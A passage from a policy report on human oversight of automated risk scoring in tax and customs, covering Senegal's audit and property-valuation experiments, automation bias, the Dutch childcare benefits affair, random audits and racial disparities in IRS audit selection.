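Aslett and colleagues rate automated cargo inspection as low-risk but still recommend human involvement. The low rating is reasonable if the software only suggests which containers to open, but too low if software alone decides that an image shows nothing suspicious and releases the container, because a missed weapon can do far more harm than an unnecessary search.

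### The temptation to automate and forget

Aslett and colleagues rate channel selection as mature and high in potential value, but also as high-risk and only moderately easy to explain. They warn against the temptation to "automate and forget" it. A risk engine is easy to forget because it continues to assign channels even when its rules are out of date. Trade keeps moving, checks on held shipments still find some errors, and importers don't report wrongly released shipments.

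In SISAM's own test, for example, the share of licensing errors it found hardly rose as the share of items checked went from 10% to 15%, then jumped. Jambeiro Filho concluded that the system must have been misjudging some group of goods, possibly because it adapted slowly when the law changed which products need a licence. This was visible in a plot of the results for hundreds of thousands of items, but an officer looking at one declaration couldn't have noticed it.

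Another fault appeared in a much smaller test of CLASSIF, a Brazilian customs tool that uses SISAM's data to suggest tariff codes to importers from a description of the goods. When staff tried it on ten difficult products from a journal article, it gave the correct full code for six and included the correct broader heading among its suggestions for three. It failed completely on the tenth, and staff traced the failure to "garbage" in the knowledge base of SISAM, which had by then been analysing declarations for about ten years.

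Customs could respond to the IMF warning by putting an officer in the loop for every release, but few ports could do this without long queues or approvals made in seconds. Officers on the loop can stop some bad releases if an alert or a ranked list directs them to the right shipments. To find the rest, customs depends on people looking for errors the risk engine did not predict, most directly through random inspections. At one customs agency, random inspections found 20 times as many violations as the engine had predicted, according to McKinsey's *Using advanced analytics to improve performance in customs agencies*. This example deserves some caution because McKinsey is a consultancy.

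## Whether human review improves on the score

Random inspections can reveal what customs software misses, but not whether an officer who reviews a case decides better than the software would alone. There are good reasons to expect that she does. She may know, unlike the software, that a restaurant changed hands in June, and she can telephone the owner to hear her side. Unlike a risk score, the officer can also be held responsible for a wrong decision, because she is a named official with a superior and the owner can demand reasons from her.

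An experiment can test only one part of this argument, the claim that inspectors' knowledge is valuable. If it is, the audits inspectors choose should uncover more evasion than audits selected by score. Human responsibility has value even if inspectors decide no better than the software, because a taxpayer may want somebody to answer for a decision.

Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, points out that discretion lets inspectors use soft information, meaning knowledge that nobody has recorded, but risks misjudgment, bias and corruption. For example, an inspector who knows a restaurant owner well may choose not to audit her because they are friends.

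In one field experiment in Senegal, inspectors chose better audits than a risk score did, but in another, an algorithm valued property better than officials did.

### Choosing audits in Senegal

Until 2018, inspectors chose every audit in Senegal. They used rules of thumb, such as leaving out firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formula. The tax administration then used a risk score to choose about half of the audit programme in the participating tax centres. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the design in detail.

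Their score combined two kinds of warning sign. Discrepancies were mismatches between a firm's declarations and data from customs, trading partners and public bodies. Anomalies were figures that looked odd beside those of similar firms. The economists ranked firms within comparable groups, using an explicit formula that inspectors could easily understand. They did not use machine learning, partly because records of past audits were too limited.

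The experiment covered two types of audit. In a full audit, a team collects information at the firm's premises, sometimes for several weeks, and can keep requesting more for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector checks the firm's returns from her office.

| Type of audit | Chosen by officials | Chosen by the score | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 50% | 50% | None |
| Desk audit | 45% | 45% | 10% |

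For some desk audits, randomly chosen from all three groups, the inspector also received a summary of the main risks the score had detected, along with the outside data on the firm.

Inspectors then worked through both lists. In the latest results, reported in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those on the other list, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption. This weakens the common argument that automatic selection curbs corruption, although inspectors still settle the bill with each firm when an algorithm only chooses which firms to audit.

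Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues estimated that a more sophisticated algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. According to *README* (2025), the guide to their code, they used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They attribute the overall result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

The experiment is good evidence that Senegal's inspectors know something useful, but the design favoured them in some respects. Each inspector knew which desk cases she had picked. Superiors pressed inspectors to work equally hard on both lists, but the experiment did not change inspectors' pay or career incentives, so they could still put more effort into their own choices. Extra time on a case may uncover evasion that a hurried audit would miss, which would make the inspectors' selection look better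 than it was.

The lower completion rate is harder to interpret. An inspector who never opens a case on the algorithm's list has in effect overridden it. She may know that the firm shut down last year, or she may distrust a case chosen by a formula. In an April 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer and her co-authors rule out recorded differences between the firms on the two lists as the explanation, but unrecorded knowledge and distrust both remain possible. Either would also reduce the algorithm's measured yield if the researchers count audits that never took place as having found nothing.

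In the 2022 results, the risk summaries made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly increase what the audits found. Some of the reluctance may therefore have come from not knowing why the score had selected a firm, or from the work of finding out. In Brazil, explanations similarly made customs officers more willing to use SISAM.

Inspectors also chose larger firms, whose revenues were on average 50% to 80% higher than those of firms selected using the score. This may explain part of their success, because the same rate of evasion costs the treasury more at a larger firm. Picking large firms requires little local knowledge, and an administration could do it with a formula that multiplies the probability of error by the amount at stake.

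The score's performance relative to inspectors also depended on third-party data. In the 2022 results, the score was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms that appeared in customs or treasury records, and less likely at other firms. Only about 28% of taxpayers had any third-party data. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, listed the role of such data among their questions when they registered the trial, which makes it somewhat less likely that the pattern arose by chance. An administration could use the score to select among importers and government suppliers, and have inspectors select among the rest.

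### Why the published figures differ

The main result has changed several times. Each row below compares the algorithm's cases with the inspectors' cases.

| Version | Chance that an audit went ahead | Evasion detected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4 points lower | No significant difference |
| April 2024 | Lower | Similar amount, with faster audits and less staff time |
| 2025 | 18 points lower | 89% less, and less cost-effective |
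| Early 2026 | 17 points lower | 47% less, and less cost-effective |

(The 2022 version is not quite consistent. Its abstract puts the inspectors ahead in absolute amounts because they chose larger firms, but its introduction calls the amounts statistically equivalent.)

The figure of 89% still appears in the abstract that Bachas and colleagues published with the Centre for Economic Policy Research, and it appeared in their earlier abstract for the World Bank. The World Bank's catalogue now gives 47%, as does *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). The package dates from January 2026, so 47% is the later figure.

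None of the abstracts explains the revision. The completion rate hardly moved, so the change probably comes from how the team measured or averaged the amounts. These choices can greatly affect the results when many audits find nothing and a few find very large amounts.

Suppose that inspectors choose 100 firms and an algorithm chooses another 100. Audits find €10,000 each at 60 of the inspectors' firms and 40 of the algorithm's, and nothing at the others. The algorithm's audits therefore find 33% less in total. Economists often compare logarithms instead of plain amounts, so that a few very large bills don't dominate the average. Zero has no logarithm, so some economists first add one to every amount. This method puts the algorithm's shortfall at 84% if the amounts are in euros, but at 38% if the same amounts are in thousands of euros.

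File names in the replication package suggest that the team used logarithms for at least its prediction exercise, but the revision may have had a different cause. Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, ran the code for the third submission and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. Their check reduces concern about mistakes in running the code, but it doesn't show which way of averaging is best.

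In all four versions, inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. The monetary figures differ between versions, so an administration should treat 47% as a rough estimate. Even on the earlier figures, audits selected by the score detected no more evasion than those inspectors chose without a formula.

### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on its annual rental value, which is the rent the owner receives or could receive. Few owners report rents or sales, so officials have traditionally walked through neighbourhoods and judged the values themselves. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, tested alternatives during Dakar's first digital property census, which ran from June 2021 to April 2023. Their experiment covered more than 41,600 properties.

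Researchers randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, half to officials' judgment and half to an algorithm, and applied a second algorithm to the same half for comparison.

- Discretion: an official visited the property and estimated its value.
- Rule-based valuation: an official recorded the property's features, and an algorithm combined them with satellite data to predict the value. The World Bank blog on the project counts 18 such features, including the type of fence and whether there was a balcony.
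- Pure rule: an algorithm used only the location and the built area, both collected remotely.

Certified real estate assessors valued 2,289 of the properties, and the researchers used these valuations as the correct answers. The "tax base gap" is the absolute difference between a property's value on the tax roll and its market value, so undervaluing a house by one million francs counts as much as overvaluing it by one million.

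| Method | Tax base gap, compared with discretion | Effective tax rate on the most valuable fifth of properties |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | – | 1.7% |
| Rule-based valuation | 45% smaller | 5.2% |
| Pure rule | 56% smaller | 6.6% |
| Tax code, applied correctly | No gap | 8.6% |

The owner of a valuable house that could rent for 3 million francs a year should pay 258,000 francs in tax. At the average rates in the table, the bill would be 51,000 francs under discretion, 156,000 under the rule-based method and 198,000 under the pure rule. Officials using discretion also made a progressive tax regressive. Owners in the cheapest fifth paid 3.8%, more than twice the rate at the top, although the tax code implies 4.4% for them.

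The officials also treated similar houses differently. The identity of the visiting official explained 34% of the variation in the tax base gap, so an owner could pay much more tax than a neighbour with a similar house only because a different official had visited.

The evidence favours ignorance over corruption as the explanation for officials' low valuations of expensive houses. When researchers showed officials photographs of properties, the officials still undervalued the expensive ones, although they had nothing to gain from a low figure. In the field, they undervalued such houses to a similar degree whether or not they had met the owner. Prejudice also lowered some valuations. Officials valued the same photographed property 31% lower if the description called the owner retired, although retired people in the area had neither cheaper homes nor lower incomes.

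The comparison between the two algorithms is the most relevant to oversight. The rule-based version had more information and fitted the original data better, but it produced worse tax bills in use because officials entered some of the features wrongly. Entering data gave officials influence over the bills, even though an administration might regard that work as harmless support for the algorithm.

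Officials still had an advantage in one part of the market, the cheapest properties, where they were less likely than the algorithm to set a value too high. They did better there when they met the owner or when someone was renting the property. A tenant can tell them the rent. Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that a government keen to avoid overcharging poorer owners could let officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the algorithm alone for the rest. The government would first need estimated values to identify that fifth, and these would presumably have to come from the algorithm.

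The benchmark has a weakness because the researchers also used assessors' valuations to train the algorithms. If assessors shared a bias, the algorithms could learn it and score well by repeating it. The researchers tested the algorithms on properties outside the training sample, and also retrained them on values from their own surveys. The retrained algorithms predicted less well but still beat the officials. The researchers could not measure how much assessors disagree with each other, since only one assessor valued each property.

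The pure rule was also much cheaper to run, and the amounts assessed were 68% higher than under discretion. Owners paid tax worth 35 times the cost of assessment under the rule, compared with 8.5 times under discretion.

The results on acceptance suggest that taxpayers don't always want a person to decide. Homeowners who considered a hypothetical tax bill were no less willing to pay when an algorithm had set the value, and they slightly preferred the algorithm once they learned that it made the tax more equitable. But the value of a house is fairly impersonal, and people may feel differently about software that flags them for suspected fraud.

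### Why the experiments point in opposite directions

Knebelmann and colleagues offer their own explanation, which is that the officials who chose audits were highly skilled and the designers of the audit score had no reliable measure of evasion to learn from. For property, the team could calibrate its algorithms on 4,916 professional valuations. The two experiments also differ in other ways.

| | Audit selection | Property valuation |
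|---|---|---|
| What the officials did | Used experience of firms to find hidden evasion | Estimated market values they often didn't know |
| Correct answers available to the designers | Very few | 4,916 valuations |
| Type of algorithm | A formula based on international practice | A model fitted to known values |
| Who established the result | The inspectors themselves, through their audits | Independent assessors |
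| What the taxpayer could hide | Sales, profits and transactions | Very little, since a satellite can see a house |

The factors in the last two rows probably matter as much as the officials' skill. Inspectors in effect assessed their own work, while in Dakar neither the officials nor the algorithms could influence the benchmark. Dishonest firms also try to keep their sales out of the records a score uses, so an inspector who has heard a rumour about such a firm has an advantage over the score that she wouldn't have over a satellite measurement of a roof.

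Where an administration can check many past answers against an independent source, such as the market prices of houses, it might therefore expect a trained model to do better. It might expect officials to add more where people hide the facts and few reliable outcomes exist. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on only two experiments in one country.

Neither experiment tested what most administrations mean by human-in-the-loop, where an official sees the score and can reject it. Inspectors in Senegal could leave an audit undone, but nobody asked them to review the list. Judging whether such a review helps requires counting both the good and the bad recommendations that officials reject.

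### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

For simple yes-or-no decisions, the effect of review comes down to this:

net improvement = wrong recommendations corrected − right recommendations reversed

Suppose a system sorts 100 returns into those to audit and those to leave alone, and gets 80 right. A reviewer who reverses 20 of its decisions at random will, on average, correct four mistakes and overturn 16 correct decisions. To break even, at least ten of her 20 reversals have to correct mistakes. If the system gets 95 right, there are only five mistakes to correct, so 20 reversals will make the results worse however skilled she is.

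Automation bias keeps the first number in the formula low, because a reviewer who defers to the software may look only for facts that support its conclusion. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists interpreted 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. An experienced auditor may be similarly misled by a large suggested adjustment, although a tax file offers more ways to check it than a single image does.

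A reviewer who once saw the software make a foolish mistake may come to distrust it too much and reverse good recommendations as well as bad ones. This may explain part of the gap in completed audits in Senegal, but the low yield of the algorithm's cases suggests that some of the distrust was justified. Override rates are therefore as poor a guide to the quality of review as approval rates.

In experiments published in 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. People who saw an algorithm's risk score made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. They were poor at assessing the algorithm's accuracy and their own. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for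 white ones. The participants were not judges, so the numbers don't apply to professionals, but the experiments showed that adding a person can make predictions less accurate and less fair than the algorithm's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues later pooled over a hundred studies of people working with AI. As Wilson and colleagues summarise the results, the combinations performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two partners working alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, but the combination improved on people working alone when they were the better partner.

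Wilson and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but it fits the formula. A good reviewer can ignore a weak system's mistakes and still benefit from its occasional useful results, while a weak reviewer of a good system mostly overturns correct decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis covers older systems, and later ones are often more accurate. That makes a reviewer's job harder, because she has fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions she could wrongly overturn.

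Requiring the combination to match the better of the official and the software working alone is also a demanding standard. A combination can fall short of it and still do better than an unaided official, as Green and Chen's participants did when they saw the score. If the law requires an official to decide, the comparison with an unaided official may be more relevant. An administration that is free to let the software decide should consider both comparisons.

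Vaccaro's pattern suggests keeping officials out of most property valuations in Senegal, and the Dakar results are consistent with this. It also suggests showing inspectors the audit score as advice, since they did better than the score. That remains untested, apart from the summaries of risks, which did not raise the yield.

No published experiment appears to have given tax or customs officials a mix of correct and incorrect scores and counted which errors they caught. A recent study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre comes closer than most because it tested professionals. According to the EDPS, its field experiments involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put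 their employer's interests before fairness. An audit officer with a revenue target might likewise remove unprofitable cases from her list but keep unfair ones.

Ben Green went on to argue that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, should do most of the work of oversight.

### Reviewing without reasons in the Dutch benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, used a risk classification model to find benefit applications that were likely to contain errors or fraud. Staff manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these reviewers received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

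A nurse might claim help with the cost of care for two children and have her application scored as risky. The reviewer knows the score, but not whether the reason is the number of hours, the childcare provider or the nurse's income. The reviewer can ask for contracts and payment records and look for anything out of order. Childcare paperwork is complicated, so a determined reviewer may well find a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. That fault will seem to confirm the score, even though the reviewer can't tell whether the two are related.

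One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A reviewer working file by file could hardly have discovered the discrimination, because she didn't know how many of the applications the model had cleared had foreign names on them.

The IRS hides the scores of corporate returns from the staff who classify them, so that they judge the returns independently. The Dutch reviewers knew the model's result but not what produced it, so they had reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to check.

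Better information about the score would have helped only partly. A reviewer who saw "not a Dutch national" among the reasons for a score might have objected, or might have trusted the model's designers. Much of the harm also came from rules that reviewers would have worked under even with perfect information about the score. The administration often demanded that parents repay their entire benefit because of a small fault, and it treated many of them as fraudsters.

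### What might make review better

The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, training them, letting them disagree with the system without fear, and designing screens that make them think for themselves. The evidence for these measures varies, and little of it comes from tax or customs.

Time is the simplest condition. The EDPS cites a paper on aviation and similar work that links time pressure to stronger automation bias. It also notes that some checks take longer than others, and judging a tax return takes longer than spotting a swimming pool in a photograph. The audit officer with two hours for 60 returns, or two minutes each, therefore has a good reason to ask for fewer. Her manager still can't tell from this evidence whether ten minutes each would be enough, or whether the extra time would improve her choices at all.

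Training reviewers is better supported. The EDPS wants them to learn how the system works and to practise on cases in which it was wrong, and cites research showing that direct experience of such failures can reduce automation bias. A customs trainer could show officers the tungsten carbide declaration alongside cases in which SISAM's suggested code was wrong. Reviewers should also learn whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm in their job.

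In the Dakar experiment, Knebelmann and colleagues found that more training, more practice or better screening of recruits would not have substantially improved officials' valuations, which is a reason not to expect too much from such measures. But these officials needed knowledge of property prices rather than a better understanding of software, so the result does not contradict the research on automation bias.

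The evidence that reviewers need authority to override a score comes mainly from experience with past systems. From 2014 to 2019, a Polish employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax office data. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management set volume targets.

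Both cases make it very plausible that formal authority is worthless if managers punish people for using it. Neither shows how much better the decisions would have been if people could have used their authority without being punished. Senegal's inspectors had plenty of freedom to leave cases alone, and it isn't clear that they always used it well.

The research on screens is more extensive but also more contradictory, including on whether explanations help. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from a right answer. But in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with limited, easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate. Other researchers have also found that explanations can increase overreliance.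 The plain-language reasons that SISAM displays could therefore either help or mislead an officer.

To counter anchoring, Sterz and colleagues suggest that the reviewer decide before she sees the system's output. The EDPS reports that some radiology workflows already encourage this. In tax, the administration could also use her first answer to record how often the score changed her mind. Reviewing this way takes time, so it suits a list of 60 returns better than a queue of 10,000 import declarations.

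| Measure | Evidence outside tax and customs | Evidence with tax or customs officials |
|---|---|---|
| More time per case | Research links time pressure to automation bias | Apparently none |
| Training on the system's failures | Research reports less automation bias | None directly; more training would have done little for property valuation in Dakar |
| Authority to disagree | Case histories in which its absence made review useless | Senegal's inspectors could leave cases alone, but the experiment did not vary this |
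| Explanations | Experiments with conflicting results | In Senegal, risk summaries led to more audits but no significantly higher yield |
| Own judgment before seeing the score | Some use in radiology | The IRS hides some scores but has no separate results |

A second reviewer can help if the first is tired or biased. The EDPS distinguishes between reviews in sequence, where the second person sees the first decision, and reviews in parallel, where neither sees the other's. Tax supervisors normally work in sequence, which makes it easy to agree with the auditor. An administration would learn more if two officers each chose 20 returns from the same 60 without consulting each other, because every disagreement would mark a case that needs discussion. This doubles the work, so the administration could reserve it for large bills or a small sample of files.

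Reviewers also lose concentration when errors are rare. Some X-ray screening systems therefore insert fake images of weapons and immediately show the operator whether she spotted them. Customs could use this method with its own scanners, which would also measure how much the reviewers catch.

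## How oversight from above works

More time, better training and clearer screens are all meant to make the review of individual cases work. Ben Green thinks governments should stop relying on such review as their main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that prescribe it. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The most demanding ones call for the official to understand the software's output and weigh it against all other relevant factors.

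Green argues that people can't reliably oversee automated decisions. In the studies he collects, people defer to software even after training and explicit instructions to check it, and their overrides tend to make the result worse. He argues that the problem is also structural, since an authority usually adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

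If so, a rule requiring human review can do harm. It reassures the public about software that might otherwise be unacceptable, and it shifts the blame for errors from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when the public became concerned, it described the algorithm as a mere second opinion that a person had to review.

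Green proposes replacing this with two-stage "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any human review it proposes works. It would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. If a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or drop it.

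The claim that people can't oversee software effectively is too broad for tax audit. Much of Green's evidence comes from courts and experiments, and Senegal's inspectors chose better audits than those selected by the score, although they were choosing cases, not reviewing a score. This objection doesn't undermine his remedy, because an authority whose officials do improve on the software can show this in a trial.

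A more serious objection is that aggregate review comes late. Suppose the mother whose letter went to her old flat loses her tax credit in April. A manager who studies the year's results in December may notice that too many such letters go unanswered and change the procedure. The change helps next year's parents, but the mother has already gone eight months without the money and nobody has considered her case.

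Green accepts part of this. He cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context, and he doesn't want governments to leave everything to algorithms. An authority can follow both arguments by justifying the system before using it and giving each taxpayer access to an official who can hear her case and change the result. When managers find a faulty rule, they should also reopen the cases decided under it.

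### Who can change what

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs, which covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. In the systemic layer, they study aggregate results and may retrain or redesign the system, or change the work of the people around it. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. Human-above-the-loop oversight roughly corresponds to the last two layers.

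An auditor who drops a mistaken issue from the restaurant owner's audit works in the first layer. If she has seen three new owners in a row charged with their predecessors' sales, the fault is probably in the data, and only the analysts in the second layer can fix it. They may never hear of it unless someone is responsible for telling them. Gaube and colleagues therefore want organisations to assign every oversight role explicitly. Their framework, which came from a 2025 research seminar, is useful for dividing up the work, but they have not tested whether organisations with three layers make fewer errors.

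For a tax or customs authority, the division might look like this.

| Control | Who could hold it | Evidence that should trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a use | A senior board outside the unit that built the system | A test against the method it would replace |
| Setting thresholds and excluding variables | The head of compliance, with legal advice | Yield, the share of fruitless audits, a change in staff or law |
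| Tracking errors and overrides | Analysts, using results that officers record | Errors or overrides that cluster in one office or type of case |
| Comparing groups | A team with access to data on the groups | A difference in selection that differences in error don't explain |
| Detecting drift | Analysts | Results that fall below those at launch |
| Pausing the system | A named executive, with a deputy | An error limit fixed beforehand, or a legal breach |

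The board's workload can grow quickly. GAO counted 126 AI uses at the IRS, up from 10 in August 2022, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. If each use needed a written justification and a public review, as Green proposes for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to start with those that affect taxpayers most.

Managers can use override rates to decide which files to review, though the rates don't show whether the officer or the engine was right. If officers in one port reject 40% of the engine's red-channel assignments and officers elsewhere reject 5%, a manager should read some of that port's files. The engine may misjudge a local trade, or somebody may be taking bribes.

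Drift is a model's gradual loss of accuracy as taxpayers, goods or laws change after its training data was collected. TIGTA recommended that the IRS's chief tax compliance officer require the heads of the small-business and large-business divisions to set up a measurement plan for three selection models and correct any drift. The recommendation assigns responsibility but doesn't specify how far results may fall before someone must act. An official who sets that limit after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just below them so that no action is required.

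Customs can't stop assigning shipments to inspection channels for a week while analysts look for a fault in the automated system. To be able to pause the system, it has to keep an older set of rules ready or decide beforehand how many shipments to inspect at random. Without such a plan, the executive who can order a pause will probably never do it.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Most of these controls depend on knowing how often the system is wrong, but an authority normally learns the truth only about the cases it checks. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is a confirmed answer used to train a model, such as "this return was wrong".

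Suppose the authority audits only returns that score above 70, and florists have found a new way to hide sales that leaves their returns scoring 20. No auditor opens those returns, so the records contain no errors by florists. The next model, trained on those records, scores florists even lower. Each year's data appear to confirm the model, and its hit rate on audited returns may stay high.

Some labels are also wrong. The IRS division that audits tax credits wants a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without a correction. According to GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024), the division counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer never replied or sent too little documentation. The mother's case would therefore lower the no-change rate. Because the division plans its audits partly from past results, it may come to choose the kinds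 of people who don't answer letters, whether or not their claims were correct. GAO recommended calculating the rate without such cases, and the IRS agreed.

### Checking cases by chance

Random audits correct the first problem because the score does not affect who is sampled. In the IRS's National Research Program, examiners check about 15,000 tax returns a year. The agency groups taxpayers by income and the credits they claim, then draws returns at random from each group. Examiners go through these returns almost line by line, while an ordinary audit focuses on particular issues.

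The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. It also bases the DIF score on them, rather than on audits that an earlier score selected. The programme accounted for only about 2% of the returns audited for tax year 2014, but it is unpopular because it puts honest people through a long examination.

Examiners miss some errors even in random audits. In a June 2024 report, GAO noted that the IRS adds a statistical correction for undetected errors, which raises its estimate of the tax that individuals failed to report from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The correction makes up almost half of that estimate, and the IRS had not studied why examiners miss so much. Random selection removes the bias in who gets checked, but any examiner may miss a well-hidden foreign account.

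Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether the IRS could use the same audits to collect money and to measure errors. Working with the agency, they simulated several ways of choosing returns to audit, using random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population.

Picking the returns with the highest predicted yield did well on revenue but gave a badly biased estimate of errors overall. Adding even a few random picks greatly reduced the bias, without guaranteeing that it was gone. The researchers therefore designed a method that groups most returns by predicted yield, favours the high groups, and picks at random within each group. Every return keeps some chance of selection, and the authority knows what that chance is. It can then correct its estimate by giving more weight to the returns that were unlikely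 to be picked:

estimated average error = sum of (error found ÷ chance of selection) ÷ number of returns

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 returns, 100 have high scores. The authority audits half of these and finds an average error of €2,000. It audits a tenth of the other 900 and finds an average error of €100.

| Group | Returns | Chance of selection | Audits | Error found | Error found ÷ chance |
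|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 | 50% | 50 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Low score | 900 | 10% | 90 | €9,000 | €90,000 |

The average error among the 140 audited returns is about €779, but the weighted estimate of the average for all 1,000 is €290. If the authority had given the low group no chance of audit, no weighting could have brought that group's €90,000 of error into the estimate.

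The more the method favours high scores, the more money it raises, but the less precise its estimate becomes, because a few unlikely picks carry very large weights. Somebody above the loop has to choose the balance between revenue and precision. Henderson and colleagues found that their method raised about as much revenue as the alternatives. They tested it on past audits, so the results don't show how taxpayers would respond if the IRS used it.

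Customs has an even better reason to explore, since traders change their goods and routes faster than most people change their tax affairs, and an inspection takes hours instead of months. The lottery that SISAM's developers built could serve this purpose if customs recorded each shipment's chance of inspection and weighted the results in the same way. If every shipment has some chance of being inspected, the lottery also covers kinds of smuggling that no rule describes yet. EU customs law sets no minimum for random checks, so managers have to protect them when staff are short.

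The sampling itself now needs supervision, because the IRS has been piloting AI to choose returns for the research programme. Accounting Today reports that GAO asked for written procedures for validating updates to the models. If a mistaken update left a group of taxpayers out of the sample, the IRS would lose its main way to notice errors in that group.

### Race and audits in the United States

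Random audits also helped to explain an unintended racial disparity in IRS audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits of them. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They then calculated the difference in audit rates in two ways.

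- The first method splits each person between the groups. Someone with an 80% probability counts as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.
- The second method fits a straight line to the relation between the probability and the audit rate, and compares its two ends. This overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are linked to audits for other reasons, such as low income.

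If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked this on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The lower estimate puts the audit rates at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The higher estimate puts the gap at 1.34 points. Other ways of estimating race, and data for four other tax years, gave similar results.

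Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap. Within the group of claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. (The exact shares depend on how one divides up the gap.)

Software called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, without manual review at the selection stage. It looks mainly for people who claim credits they are not entitled to. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate selecting returns with other aims, while keeping the number of audits the same.

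| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| By true overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The two rows based on true amounts show whom the authority would select if it already knew what each audit would find. They separate the effect of prediction errors from the effect of what the authority chooses to look for. Even with perfect prediction, an authority looking for overclaimed credits would have selected Black claimants almost twice as often as others, while one looking for total unpaid tax would have selected them less often than others.

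The two aims target different kinds of mistake. Wrongly claiming a child produces a large error in credits. Such errors were more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because the rules stop unmarried partners from claiming each other's children. The largest total underpayments came from people with substantial business income who reported so little of it that they appeared poor enough for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black.

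Prediction also added to the disparity, since the gap in actual audits was larger than the difference in overclaiming would imply. The researchers suspect that data on matters such as child custody predict errors less well for some groups than for others. They could not publish details of the IRS's model, so their evidence that the model's aim contributed to the disparity is indirect, but it is still strong because their simulated search for overclaimed credits produced audit rates close to the real ones.

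### What a reviewer would have seen

An official who reviewed these cases one by one would probably have approved them. Suppose an unmarried father claims a daughter, but custody records suggest that she lives with her mother. That is a sound reason for an audit. In the simulation that selected returns by predicted overclaiming, 89% of those selected contained an underpayment, so checking the outcomes would have made the official more confident.

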